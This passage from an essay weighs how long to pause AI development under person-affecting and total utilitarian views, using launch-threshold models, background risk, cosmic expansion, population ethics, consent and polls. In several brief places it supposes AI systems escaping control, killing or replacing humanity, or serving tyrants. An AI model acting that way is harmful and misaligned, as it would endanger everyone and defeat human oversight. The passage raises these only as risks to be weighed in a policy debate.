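A further assumption is that civilisation ends on a date fixed by physics, so that starting later leaves less time. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought), Ord considers what happens if progress itself causes the end, such as through a destructive discovery. Advancing progress by a year would then bring the end a year closer. He compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. If progress does cause the end, a year's pause would add a year of life at today's standard and take nothing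 away later.

### Bostrom's advice about people already alive

Bostrom's conclusion in the 2003 paper is less definite for people who hold the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He considered that a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should regard existential risk as very important, but might do more good by working on something else.

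Bostrom then argued that some existing people might live that long. He thought technological forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. If success meant a billion years of life, a 1% chance would be worth ten million years on average, far more than the 40 that people would otherwise have. This holds only if extra years and abilities keep their value. Bostrom pointed out that each extra dollar soon adds less, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, but he doubted that the value of longer life and greater mental powers would fall off as quickly.

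On these assumptions, existing people have even more to lose from extinction, but they also need the technology to arrive before they die. The person-affecting view therefore still favours more speed than the total utilitarian view does.

### What cosmic expansion takes each year

Cosmology gives a more exact figure for the yearly loss. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, defines the affectable universe as the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies keep passing out of range. The region now has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies.

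The region of the universe we can reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. That is three galaxies a year. The first two rows below are calculated from that share, and the others are Ord's.

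| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 50 years | 0.000001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Slower spacecraft would reach far fewer galaxies, but the share of reachable galaxies lost to a given delay would be almost the same at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

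Multiplying these shares by the chance that a launch succeeds gives the break-even risk reduction. If the catastrophe probability is 20%, one more year of waiting has to lower it by only 0.000000016 percentage points. The figure for people now alive, with the real death rate, was 0.54 points, more than 30 million times as high. A fifty-year pause would make up for its cosmic losses if it lowered the risk by one part in 100 million. By Ord's figures, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's minimum.

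The energy that stars burn during a delay adds little to this. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If a civilisation could collect energy that way, all the light stars will ever produce would be less than a fiftieth of what it could get from the same matter. The engineering may be impossible, but Ord's point weakens the claim that every second of delay wastes irreplaceable energy. Some computation might even benefit from waiting, since erasing information takes less energy in a colder universe.

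Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has the same density everywhere and at all times. Current measurements fit that assumption, but the universe would have a very different future under other theories. This uncertainty hardly matters for a decision about AI, because even if the real loss were a thousand times greater, a fifty-year pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.001 percentage points to make up for it.

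The stopping rule gives the best length for a pause if cosmic expansion is the only cost of delay. With a starting risk of 20%, that length is about 1,600 years if safety improves by 1% a year, 175 years at 10%, and 29 years at 50%. Even the 29-year pause would end only once the risk fell below one in a billion, which is too small for anyone to measure. The loss from cosmic expansion therefore limits a pause in theory, but it isn't a reason to end one after a few years or decades.

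### Background risk

If a civilisation delays AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone before AI arrives to prevent it. Binder's 2021 model gives a rule for when to launch AI based on this background risk.

Let h be the background risk per year and p the catastrophe probability of a launch today. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − p. Waiting a year first exposes civilisation to a risk h of losing that chance, so the expected loss is h × (1 − p). During the same year, safety research lowers p, and each point by which it falls is a point added to the chance of success. Waiting therefore helps as long as

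*yearly fall in p ÷ (1 − p) > h*

If safety improves steadily at the continuous rate r, the yearly fall is rp, and the launch threshold is

*p∗ = h / (h + r)*

The rule assumes that a successful launch leads to a future so valuable that the years before it hardly count, and that this future is equally good whenever the launch happens. These are the best waits for two background rates:

| Safety progress per year | Background risk per year | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
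|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 79 years | 170 years |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | None | 3 months |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 10% | 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.14% | 7 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 1% | 1.4% | 4 years | 5 years |

A background risk of 0.1% a year is five million times as large as the yearly loss from cosmic expansion. It shortens the best wait in the third row from 175 years to 29.

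Binder's rule uses background risk where Bostrom's uses the death rate. Counting future generations therefore lengthens the best pause only if the yearly chance of losing civilisation is lower than the yearly chance that a living person dies. In the fourth row, where background risk is 1%, the best wait is shorter than the eleven years that people now alive should wait when the death rate is 0.76%.

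A rate that high seems unlikely today, since it would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century even without a launch. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the present rate at about 0.1% a year, a figure popularized by the economist Nicholas Stern in 2007. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, or a little over 0.2% a year, including the danger from AI itself. Natural dangers such as asteroids are much smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years. If those were the only background risk, the best wait in the third row would be 93 years.

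Only the chance that a disaster ends civilisation for good belongs in h. A war that killed a billion people would be terrible, but civilisation might recover from it. The deaths from such a war belong in the person-affecting models.

The background risk during a pause would also depend on when the pause begins. Gan separates the danger of building stronger models from the danger of using existing ones, and a pause stops only the first. If governments stop at human-level AI, that AI might still escape control or help someone make a weapon. A late pause could therefore have a background risk closer to 1% than to 0.1%. With 10% safety progress and a 20% starting risk, raising the background risk from 0.1% to 1% would shorten the best wait from 29 years to 8.

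Governments could also make waiting safer by reducing background risk during the pause, for example by improving detection of new diseases or keeping fewer nuclear weapons on high alert. In the same example, reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% would lengthen the best pause by about 21 years, so supporters of a long pause have a strong reason to work on these other dangers.

### The chance that civilisation stalls

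Humanity might also survive but never build advanced AI, because a temporary ban becomes permanent or civilisation declines. For a total utilitarian, this could be nearly as bad as extinction, though much of the future's value would remain if people could eventually settle other star systems without superintelligence.

Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. After a ten-year pause, the risk from launching is 7%, and the overall chance of success has risen from 80% to 92%. The pause is then better than an immediate launch if the chance that it prevents a launch forever is below about 13%.

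If the chance of stalling builds up year by year, it can be added to the background risk in the rule. An extra 0.5% a year cuts the best wait from 29 years to 12. No one has a reliable estimate of this chance, but on the impersonal view, it could limit a pause far more than anything that happens to distant galaxies.

If nothing else could go wrong, even a thousand-year ban would be almost harmless, because it would put only about one part in five million of the reachable universe out of reach. But if other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving until the ban ended.

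### Whether faster growth is safer

Economists have made a version of this argument about technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on which technologies exist. Some, such as tools for engineering viruses, increase it, and others, such as vaccines, reduce it. If civilisation is passing through a dangerous period on its way to a safe one, faster progress leaves less time for something to go wrong.

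Suppose the present level of technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the next level carries 0.3%, and every later level is safe.

| Speed of progress | Years at 0.1% risk | Years at 0.3% risk | Chance of surviving the first century | Chance of surviving for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 50 | 82% | 82% |
| Twice as fast | 25 | 25 | 90% | 90% |
| None | Unlimited | 0 | 90% | 0% |

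In this model, faster progress brings the more dangerous period closer, which may look reckless to people living at the time, but it improves civilisation's chance of surviving for good. If progress stops, civilisation does better for the first two centuries than it would with ordinary growth, but even a small yearly risk eventually destroys it. Concern for the next hundred years is therefore a better reason to halt technological progress than concern for the distant future.

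Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might pass. As in Jones's models, staying alive matters more to people as they get richer, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk rises at first, because new technology arrives while people are still relatively poor, and then falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of the argument, in which society grows until it is rich enough to "pivot to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their explanation partly as a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had pointed out that people who say the dangerous period will end usually give little reason for thinking so.

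The result holds only under demanding conditions. It must be possible to reduce risk without reducing consumption, and the value of extra consumption must fall faster than it does with logarithmic utility. Otherwise, even the best policy in the model eventually ends in catastrophe. Governments must also choose safety policies sensibly, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite researchers who think existing policy is far from the best.

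The argument also depends on where the danger comes from. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of destroying the world, developing inventions twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same, as it does in Jones's models. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster increases the total risk. When all the danger comes from taking new steps, stopping completely is the safest choice. Bostrom's launch is a step of this kind, so the case for fast growth doesn't directly apply to it.

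An AI pause would also leave most other technology free to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back a dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace of technology. In one of their examples, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve with time, however fast technology moves. Acceleration then brings dangerous technology before the protection is ready, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Advocates of a pause believe that progress in AI safety research similarly depends mostly on time rather than on how fast AI advances.

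Even where the argument applies, the effect is modest. In the paper's main simulation, today's risk is 0.1% a year and the chance of surviving for good is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, stopping all technological progress for ten years would lower it by about 0.65 points. If safety research cut a 20% AI risk by a tenth each year, ten years of it would lower that risk by about 13 points.

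In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This rate is for technology as a whole, so the conclusion is compatible with a pause in the most dangerous part of it. Some readers have nonetheless taken it as a general case against caution. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, sums up the lesson as "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the essay also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that permanent stagnation can reduce the risk from advanced experiments by avoiding them altogether.

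Critics raised other doubts about the link between wealth and safety. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought stagnation might be better if the coming peak of risk is far above today's level. In the illustration above, a peak of 5% a year for fifty years would leave only an 8% chance of surviving. Growth would still be better than permanent stagnation in the very long run, but a pause that lowered the peak would be much better than either.

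*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a problem specific to advanced AI. If people lock in an AI's values before they realise that growth increases existential risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and do too little about it. Greater wealth would not help then, because people would no longer decide how much to spend on safety.

### If AI carried on without humans

All these calculations treat an AI catastrophe as the loss of nearly everything valuable in the future. One opponent of delay argues that a utilitarian can't assume this. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed or replaced humanity might settle the galaxies. If those AIs had feelings or preferences that matter morally, their future could contain a vast amount of well-being.

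A utilitarian gives no being extra weight because of its species. So, the argument goes, anyone who considers human extinction an astronomical loss even when thriving AIs would follow must be relying on a preference for the human species, which utilitarianism doesn't supply. The critic agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people who died, but counts their deaths as a loss to existing people, to be weighed against the deaths that delay would cause. By that comparison, the critic holds, developing AI quickly does much better than delaying it.

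The critic allows that a utilitarian could still have good reasons to delay. The AIs might not be conscious, they might create immense suffering, or they might care less than humans do about the well-being of others. But the critic objects that people who use the astronomical waste argument seldom defend any of these claims.

Bostrom's own work partly supports the critic. His estimate of 10^29 lives per second counts simulated people running on computers, so anyone who relies on it already accepts that a mind can matter without a biological brain. His definition of existential risk also covers the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AIs made on Earth.

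Defenders of delay replied that the claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one is strong and needs its own evidence. They thought it was an open question whether AIs would have morally relevant experiences or preferences. The critic answered that an AI civilisation might also be better than ours, and that preferring the human one by default is the bias at issue.

Others objected to judging the future from a neutral standpoint at all. People value many things besides total well-being, and they can expect their descendants to share more of those values than AIs would, because they have genes and culture in common. The critic replied that developers train AIs on human writing, and that every generation already dies and gives way to one with different values. But a new generation does not normally kill the one before it, and parents have a good deal of influence over their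 children's values.

Equal value is a stronger assumption than it seems. The table below extends Binder's rule to an AI-run future worth some fraction of a human one. In the table, safety improves by 10% a year, the background risk is 0.1%, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 20%.

| Value of the AI-run future | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Half the human one | 1.9% | 22 years |
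| 90% of the human one | 9.4% | 7 years |
| 96% of the human one | 23.5% | None |

Someone who thinks an AI-run future would be half as good as a human-run one should still wait for more than two decades. Delay stops being worthwhile only when the two futures are almost equally good, and even then only because other dangers threaten both. Without those dangers, waiting about 145 years would still be justified if an AI-run future were worth 96% as much as a human-run one, because 4% of an astronomical amount is still enormous. Nobody can estimate the value of an AI civilisation to within a few percent, or say with confidence which future would be better, so a planner who relied on the total view alone would be basing the decision on a guess.

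For a reader who accepts equal value, only the effect on people now alive remains to be considered. The critic considered a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the present population, would die during those years, compared with a reduction in risk of one percentage point. Attributing all those deaths to the pause assumes that AI would have prevented them. The critic also took the 2% figure from someone who had offered it only as a defensible lower bound. That person agreed that a pause would be a mistake for someone who gives no weight to future lives and expects it to reduce the risk by less than about one point a year, but expected a larger reduction. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a ten-year pause reduces it by 13 points, which is more than the 8.3% of people who would die during the pause.

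## Whether only people alive today should count, and what they want

The best wait for people alive today is about 11 years, assuming a 20% starting risk, safety progress of 10% a year and a realistic death rate. It rises to 29 years if future generations also count and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk. Choosing between the two figures means deciding whether a catastrophe would be worse because it would prevent future people from existing, which philosophers have disagreed about for half a century.

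### Whose interests count

Person-affecting views start from the idea that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attitude behind them by saying that we want to make people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The views differ on who that someone can be.

| View | Whose interests count | Children born during a pause | Later generations |
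|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive when the choice is made | No | No |
| Necessitarianism | People who will exist whatever we choose | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Actualism | Everyone who does in fact exist at some time | Yes | Yes, if there are any |
| Asymmetric views | Everyone, but never coming into existence is no loss | Yes | Only as a reason not to create miserable lives |
| Total view (impersonal) | Everyone who might exist | Yes | Yes |

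Bostrom's models are presentist, meaning that they count only people alive today. If an AI launched ten years from now killed everyone, more than a billion of the dead would be children under ten, and a presentist deciding today would give their deaths no weight. Yet almost anyone would condemn a person who hid a bomb with a ten-year timer in a primary school, even though most of its victims would not have been born when the timer started. In one online debate about AI, a participant guessed that few people would count only those alive today, and that most would count everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe, or those people's descendants as well.

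Necessitarianism has almost the same problem, because which children people conceive depends on chance, and a policy as large as an AI pause would soon change nearly every conception. Actualism includes the schoolchildren, but how bad it makes a risky AI launch look depends on the outcome. If the launch kills everyone, later generations never exist and so lose nothing, but if it succeeds, they do exist and their happiness counts in its favour.

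Much of the appeal of person-affecting views comes from the conclusions they avoid. They explain why a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody. They also avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, the total view's implication that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. And they don't let the interests of possible people outweigh those of everyone alive. One critic of delay suspected that many effective altruists would let 90% of humanity die of old age to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The total view does imply that they should, if no other danger threatens civilisation during the wait.

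### Different people in every future

Parfit also raised the best-known difficulty for these views, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so parents who conceive a month later have a different child. A five-year pause would change where people work and whom they meet, and after a century or two everyone alive would probably be someone who would not have existed without the pause.

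A hurried launch might kill nobody but leave the world with a mediocre government that no one can ever remove. People in 2200 would then have lives worth living, but only half as good as lives would have been after a careful launch. They could not complain that the haste made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If an outcome is bad only when it is bad for someone, their mediocre lives are no objection to the haste, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

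A defender of this view can reply that if there are going to be people in 2200, it is better for them to be well off, but that this gives us no reason to make sure there are people in 2200. The reply is consistent, and it still doesn't count the loss of future generations among the harms of extinction. But it gives up the simple principle that made the view attractive, that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, because it implies that the haste is bad even though it is bad for no one.

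The philosopher John Broome found a logical problem with being neutral about new people. Suppose that adding Ann to the world makes it neither better nor worse, whether her life is fairly good or excellent. Both worlds with Ann are then exactly as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other, even though the excellent life is plainly better for her. One reply is that nobody can precisely rank worlds with Ann against worlds without her, so "neither better nor worse" does not mean "equally good". A planner who accepts this reply can no longer count the loss of future generations as zero, because that loss has no exact size.

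### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live briefly and in agony, because of the child's suffering. Few think a possible child's happiness gives a couple a comparable reason to conceive. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Presentism, which counts only people alive now, explains the second judgement but not the first, because it ignores the possible child's agony as well as their happiness. One participant in the AI debates rejected presentism because it gives no weight to the torture of future people, however many there are.

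Asymmetric views count future misery against an outcome but don't count future happiness in its favour. Any large future will contain some miserable lives, and on these views no amount of happiness can outweigh them, so painless extinction starts to look like the best outcome. Such a view would support waiting to launch AI until researchers had almost ruled out a future with mass suffering. One reader of Bostrom's paper who gives priority to suffering agreed with him that civilisation is in poor shape, and took this as a further reason not to launch.

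### What a person-affecting view leaves open

A person-affecting view need not be selfish. A doctor who spends her life treating strangers may hold one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the view in Bostrom's paper to that of someone who wants to avoid death and does not mind killing others to do so. Another reader objected that some people who have devoted their lives to charity sincerely hold person-affecting views about what altruism requires.

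The view that only living people matter can also count what those people want. If a living woman wants humanity to survive her, extinction frustrates her wish even if she dies happy at ninety. Bostrom's models leave such wishes out. Kulveit objected to the combination of counting only living people and counting only their well-being. This objection is more damaging than the charge of selfishness, because very few people care only about how many good years they and others now alive will have.

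### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Kulveit said that counting life-years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered the point about children with his argument that people's concerns for younger and older relatives roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had postponed. On understanding the world, he said that most devices are already black boxes to their users, and that AI could explain the world better.

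The reply about families applies only to relatives who are already alive, so it doesn't offset people's hopes for future grandchildren. A living person's wish for humanity to continue also belongs in an analysis of what is good for existing people, unless that analysis excludes preferences altogether.

Habryka argued that the framework assumes its conclusion, because anyone who thinks the present generation should gamble for its own immortality, and that only AI can provide it, will conclude that humanity should gamble on AI. His objection fits the launch-or-never model well but is too strong for the timing models. With a 20% risk, the best wait for people now alive can be zero, eight months or eleven years, depending on how fast safety improves and which death rate the planner uses. The framework is unlikely to favor a wait of several decades, but it doesn't require rushing.

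He also argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. The launch-or-never model would in fact have ruled out most such gambles, since a medieval elixir had no real chance of working. But if an alchemist really had a 4% chance of making everyone live for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing them all, the model would have favored going ahead. It would have given no weight to the 96% chance that everyone born since would never have existed.

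Bostrom answered that governments are closer to his assumption than to the impersonal one, because they put little weight on people who might exist in future millennia and not much on living foreigners. Habryka objected that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and make rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these things than on their present citizens, and may leave future generations worse off by passing on large debts.

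Both descriptions seem accurate, but Bostrom's doesn't fully support his argument. A government can care ten times as much about living citizens as about future ones and still regard extinction as much worse than the deaths it involves. Habryka suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. He was confident they would call it a catastrophe, even though it would be almost no loss if only the well-being of people alive today counted.

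Bostrom regards the person-affecting stance as one part of a fuller moral view. He noted that his earlier papers had worked out an impersonal view that is even further from how governments behave. Habryka thought those papers had at least argued for their moral assumptions. Another participant thought the exercise was worthwhile simply because people do justify building AGI by the lives it would save, and it is useful to know where that reasoning leads.

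### A 97% chance of death, or 97% dead

A reader objected that Bostrom's model would equally justify killing 97% of people, and compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, more than the 40 people have without AI, so both are worth taking under the model.

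Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse. The second leaves about 250 million survivors, roughly the world's population a thousand years ago, who could have children and rebuild, while the first probably leaves nobody. To address obvious objections, the reader had the survivors chosen at random, in groups large enough to keep families and friends together. If the second deal is still horrible even then, the first must be at least as bad.

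Bostrom denied that his model implies a 97% risk is acceptable, and he gave two other replies. One was that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the outcomes are the same. The other was that a lottery equalises people's chances but leaves a very unequal result, which some egalitarians think is bad in itself.

The reader answered that the argument works at lower risks too. With a 50% starting risk and 5% progress a year, the basic model launches at a risk of 32%, which corresponds to killing nearly a third of humanity so that the rest can live longer. (The formula confirms the figure, after a wait of 8.8 years.)

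But people accept deals of the second kind when the risk is low enough. Most people think a vaccination programme for hundreds of millions of people is justified, even though it may kill a few of them whom nobody can identify beforehand, because it saves many more and those who take part have agreed. The comparison is therefore a strong objection to adding up life-years when the risk is high, but it would be a weak one at a risk of one in a million.

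### Who has to agree

Haggstrom criticised Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. In his 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he argued that a gamble with everyone's life requires people's informed consent. He concedes that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which even he finds "a bit much", so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

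A majority vote is weaker than the consent a surgeon needs. A surgeon cannot operate on a heart patient who refuses just because other patients agreed. If 60% of humanity voted for a launch, they would also be risking the lives of more than three billion people who had not. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and someone else would have to decide for them, even though they would have the most years to lose.

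A pause also binds people who reject it, including dying patients who would choose to take the risk of going ahead with AI. Haggstrom could reply that a pause is different from imposing that risk, because it leaves people with the life they already had. That is a fair reply, but it depends on the distinction between harming people and failing to help them.

Bostrom expects that the process that settles the matter will not be especially legitimate, so he thinks it is more useful to ask how various people might want to influence it. His prediction may well be right, and a patient does need to know the odds before agreeing to anything, but neither point justifies launching without agreement.

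### Fates worse than death

The worst outcome in Bostrom's models is immediate death, but several readers thought the real worst case was far worse. One feared that developers would align a superintelligence with a few powerful people, who would then rule everyone else forever. Another replied that these rulers would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. The first answered that rulers often enjoy dominance for its own sake, and that some would be cruel.

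A defender suggested that Bostrom had deliberately set such outcomes aside with the other "arcane" considerations, like the possibility that we live in a simulation. The objection is that torture and slavery happen every day, and that a technology able to repair any body could also keep a victim alive for centuries.

The basic model can include these outcomes. Suppose one failure in ten leaves people alive for 1,400 years in a state as bad as ordinary life is good, and that safety research reduces this danger along with the rest. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, the best wait rises from 8 months to 19 months. If that state is ten times as bad as ordinary life is good, the best wait is 7.3 years. With the real death rate, the same change lengthens the wait from about eleven years to about eighteen.

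Alignment research might do nothing to prevent a tyranny of this kind, since a tyrant also needs an obedient AI. Even then, the best launch date in the model is somewhat later, because a launch that may end in tyranny is worth less, so people lose less by postponing it.

### Giving up some life for later generations

One reader of the paper recalculated the launch dates for people who would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, Bostrom's 8-month wait becomes 11 years.

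The arithmetic is right. Launching after 8 months gives a life expectancy of 1,121 years, and 90% of that is 1,009. Life expectancy falls to 1,009 years if launch is delayed by 10.9 years, when the risk is down to 6.4%. The table also gives results for a smaller sacrifice and for the real death rate, with the risk at launch in brackets.

| Life expectancy given up | Latest launch, 2.5% death rate | Latest launch, 0.76% death rate |
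|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months (18.6%) | 11 years (6.1%) |
| 1% | 3.4 years (14.0%) | 17 years (3.3%) |
| 10% | 10.9 years (6.4%) | 35 years (0.5%) |

Giving up 1% of life expectancy makes the 8-month pause five times as long, because life expectancy changes very little around the best launch date. The ageing of the present population would shorten the longest waits in the right-hand column. The reader also tried giving up half of life expectancy, which postponed every launch in Bostrom's main table by at least 28 years. The reader noted that such a sacrifice achieves nothing if safety never improves.

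Giving up 10% means losing 112 years per person, almost three times the years people have left without AI. The loss would also be very unequal. At the model's death rate, 24% of people now alive, most of them old, would die before the later launch, compared with 2% before the earlier one.

The reader's method also finds the latest date people could accept, which may be later than the date they would choose. By the eleventh year, another year of waiting takes 17 years off average life expectancy and lowers the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. People would choose to wait that long only if they valued humanity's survival as much as about 2,500 years of their own lives. If they valued it at 1,400 years, they would launch after about 7 years, and at 40 years, after 11 months. In this example, mild concern for posterity therefore barely changes the date, and only strong concern extends the wait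 from months to a decade. Surveys could help show whether people care that much.

### What people say about extinction and long life

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked British and American participants to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Nearly all ranked extinction as the worst. But only about a quarter said the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between peace and 80% dying. The rest apparently judged mainly by the number of deaths, much as someone with a person-affecting view would.

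The answers depended heavily on the scenario. When the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, nearly half found extinction uniquely bad. When the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future, about three-quarters did. People who want to launch AI quickly usually promise such a future. The more the public believes them, the worse extinction is likely to seem, and the longer people may be willing to wait.

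Answers to surveys about very long lives also depend on wording. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want treatments that let them live to 120, though 68% thought most other people would. When Donner and colleagues (2016) specified good mental and physical health, a large majority of Americans wanted to reach 120 or more. This supports Bostrom's suspicion that people who say seventy or eighty years is enough are picturing frailty. But it doesn't show that people would risk death for the extra time. Haggstrom expects that, if asked, most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

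One of Bostrom's readers claimed that most people place no value on great longevity and asked what launch timing would be best for them under the models. If life after a launch would be twice as good but no longer than now, the best wait is 7 years, given 10% progress, the original death rate and a starting risk of 20%. If life would be neither longer nor better, there is no reason to launch. Another reader pointed out that many religious and conservative people find biological immortality repellent, so even a successful launch might go against what they want.

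Most Americans polled about the speed of AI development prefer caution. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, reported in October 2025 that 64% wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was proven safe, or never. None of these polls mentioned how many people might die waiting for a cure, and "slowly" could mean a delay of six months or thirty years. The polls are good evidence that people would accept some delay, but they don't show how long a delay people would accept.

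People's behaviour can suggest that they care less about future generations than they say. Critics of long pauses point to falling birth rates, public debt and the small sums that governments spend on preventing extinction. Others reply that societies spend even less on research described as anti-ageing. The critics answer that much ordinary medicine treats the effects of ageing under other names. In any case, spending is a poor guide to what people want, because they may neglect a danger they have never heard of or don't know how to reduce.

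### What a year of delay is worth

Several people have tried to say how much reduction in risk would justify a given delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) wrote that a year's delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that ten years' delay would not be worth a cut of one point. He said that nearly a billion people would die in those ten years, though at the present death rate the figure would be about 640 million.

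His second example works out at 0.1 points per year. One participant in the discussion of Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025) gave the same figure as the break-even level for a year of delay, mainly because war or another shock might leave a less careful government in charge of AI. Without such dangers, the participant would accept a year's delay for just 0.002 points.

The same participant thought ordinary moral opinion would also equate a year's delay with about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, because people care more about children living full lives than about curing old age. About 0.25% of Americans in their thirties die each year, and halving that to allow for a preference for the young gives roughly 0.1. An opponent thought the common-sense figure was nearer 1 point, because societies spend so much on health care and so little on existential risk. A third participant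 doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed 0.01%.

Some people reach a break-even figure of 1 percentage point more simply, by reasoning that about 1% of humanity dies each year. That figure is too high even for someone who counts only people now alive, because the basic model puts it at about half a point when given the real death rate and a 20% risk.

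If each price stays constant, the best pause from a 20% risk is as follows:

| Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Best pause, 10% progress | Best pause, 50% progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.1 points | 29 years | 7 years |
| 0.01 points | 51 years | 10 years |
| 0.002 points | 66 years | 13 years |

One objection to accepting a 1% risk of extinction for each year of faster progress is that a society that kept doing so would have a 63% chance of destroying itself within a century. But launching AI is a single gamble that nobody has to repeat if it succeeds, so the objection applies only to someone who would accept the same risk for every later technology.

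Even a threshold that requires each year of delay to cut the risk by 1 percentage point allows a substantial pause if waiting works. The participant who set the threshold at 0.1 points thought that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk starts at 20%, that is a reduction of 2 points a year, twice the stricter threshold. Barnett doubts that delay would help much. He argues that aeroplanes, cars and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely and fixed the faults. A commenter replied that learning from use is also a reason not to speed up, since people adapt more easily to gradual change. For policy today, the disagreement about how much waiting would reduce the risk probably matters more than the one about which threshold to use.

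Barnett also has a practical reason to focus on people alive today, whatever one thinks about future generations. Experts cannot reliably predict what a housing policy will do in thirty years, so he gives little weight to claims about the next billion years. This is persuasive for most policies, because their effects fade or mix with everything else. Human extinction is unusual because it lasts. If everyone dies this century, it is quite safe to predict that there will be no people in a thousand years. It is much harder to predict what would replace them, and Barnett's argument relies heavily on the possibility of a flourishing AI civilisation.

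### Deciding while unsure

Someone who finds both kinds of view partly convincing still has to choose a date. The simplest method is to act on whichever view seems more likely. This ignores the other view, even if it is nearly as likely and far more is at stake if it is true.

Another method multiplies what is at stake under each view by the probability that the view is correct. The total view then almost automatically outweighs the others, because if 10^23 possible lives count, even a 1% chance that it is right matters more than everything that could happen to eight billion people. The result also depends on a common unit for moral theories that disagree about what is valuable, and nobody has found one that both sides would accept.

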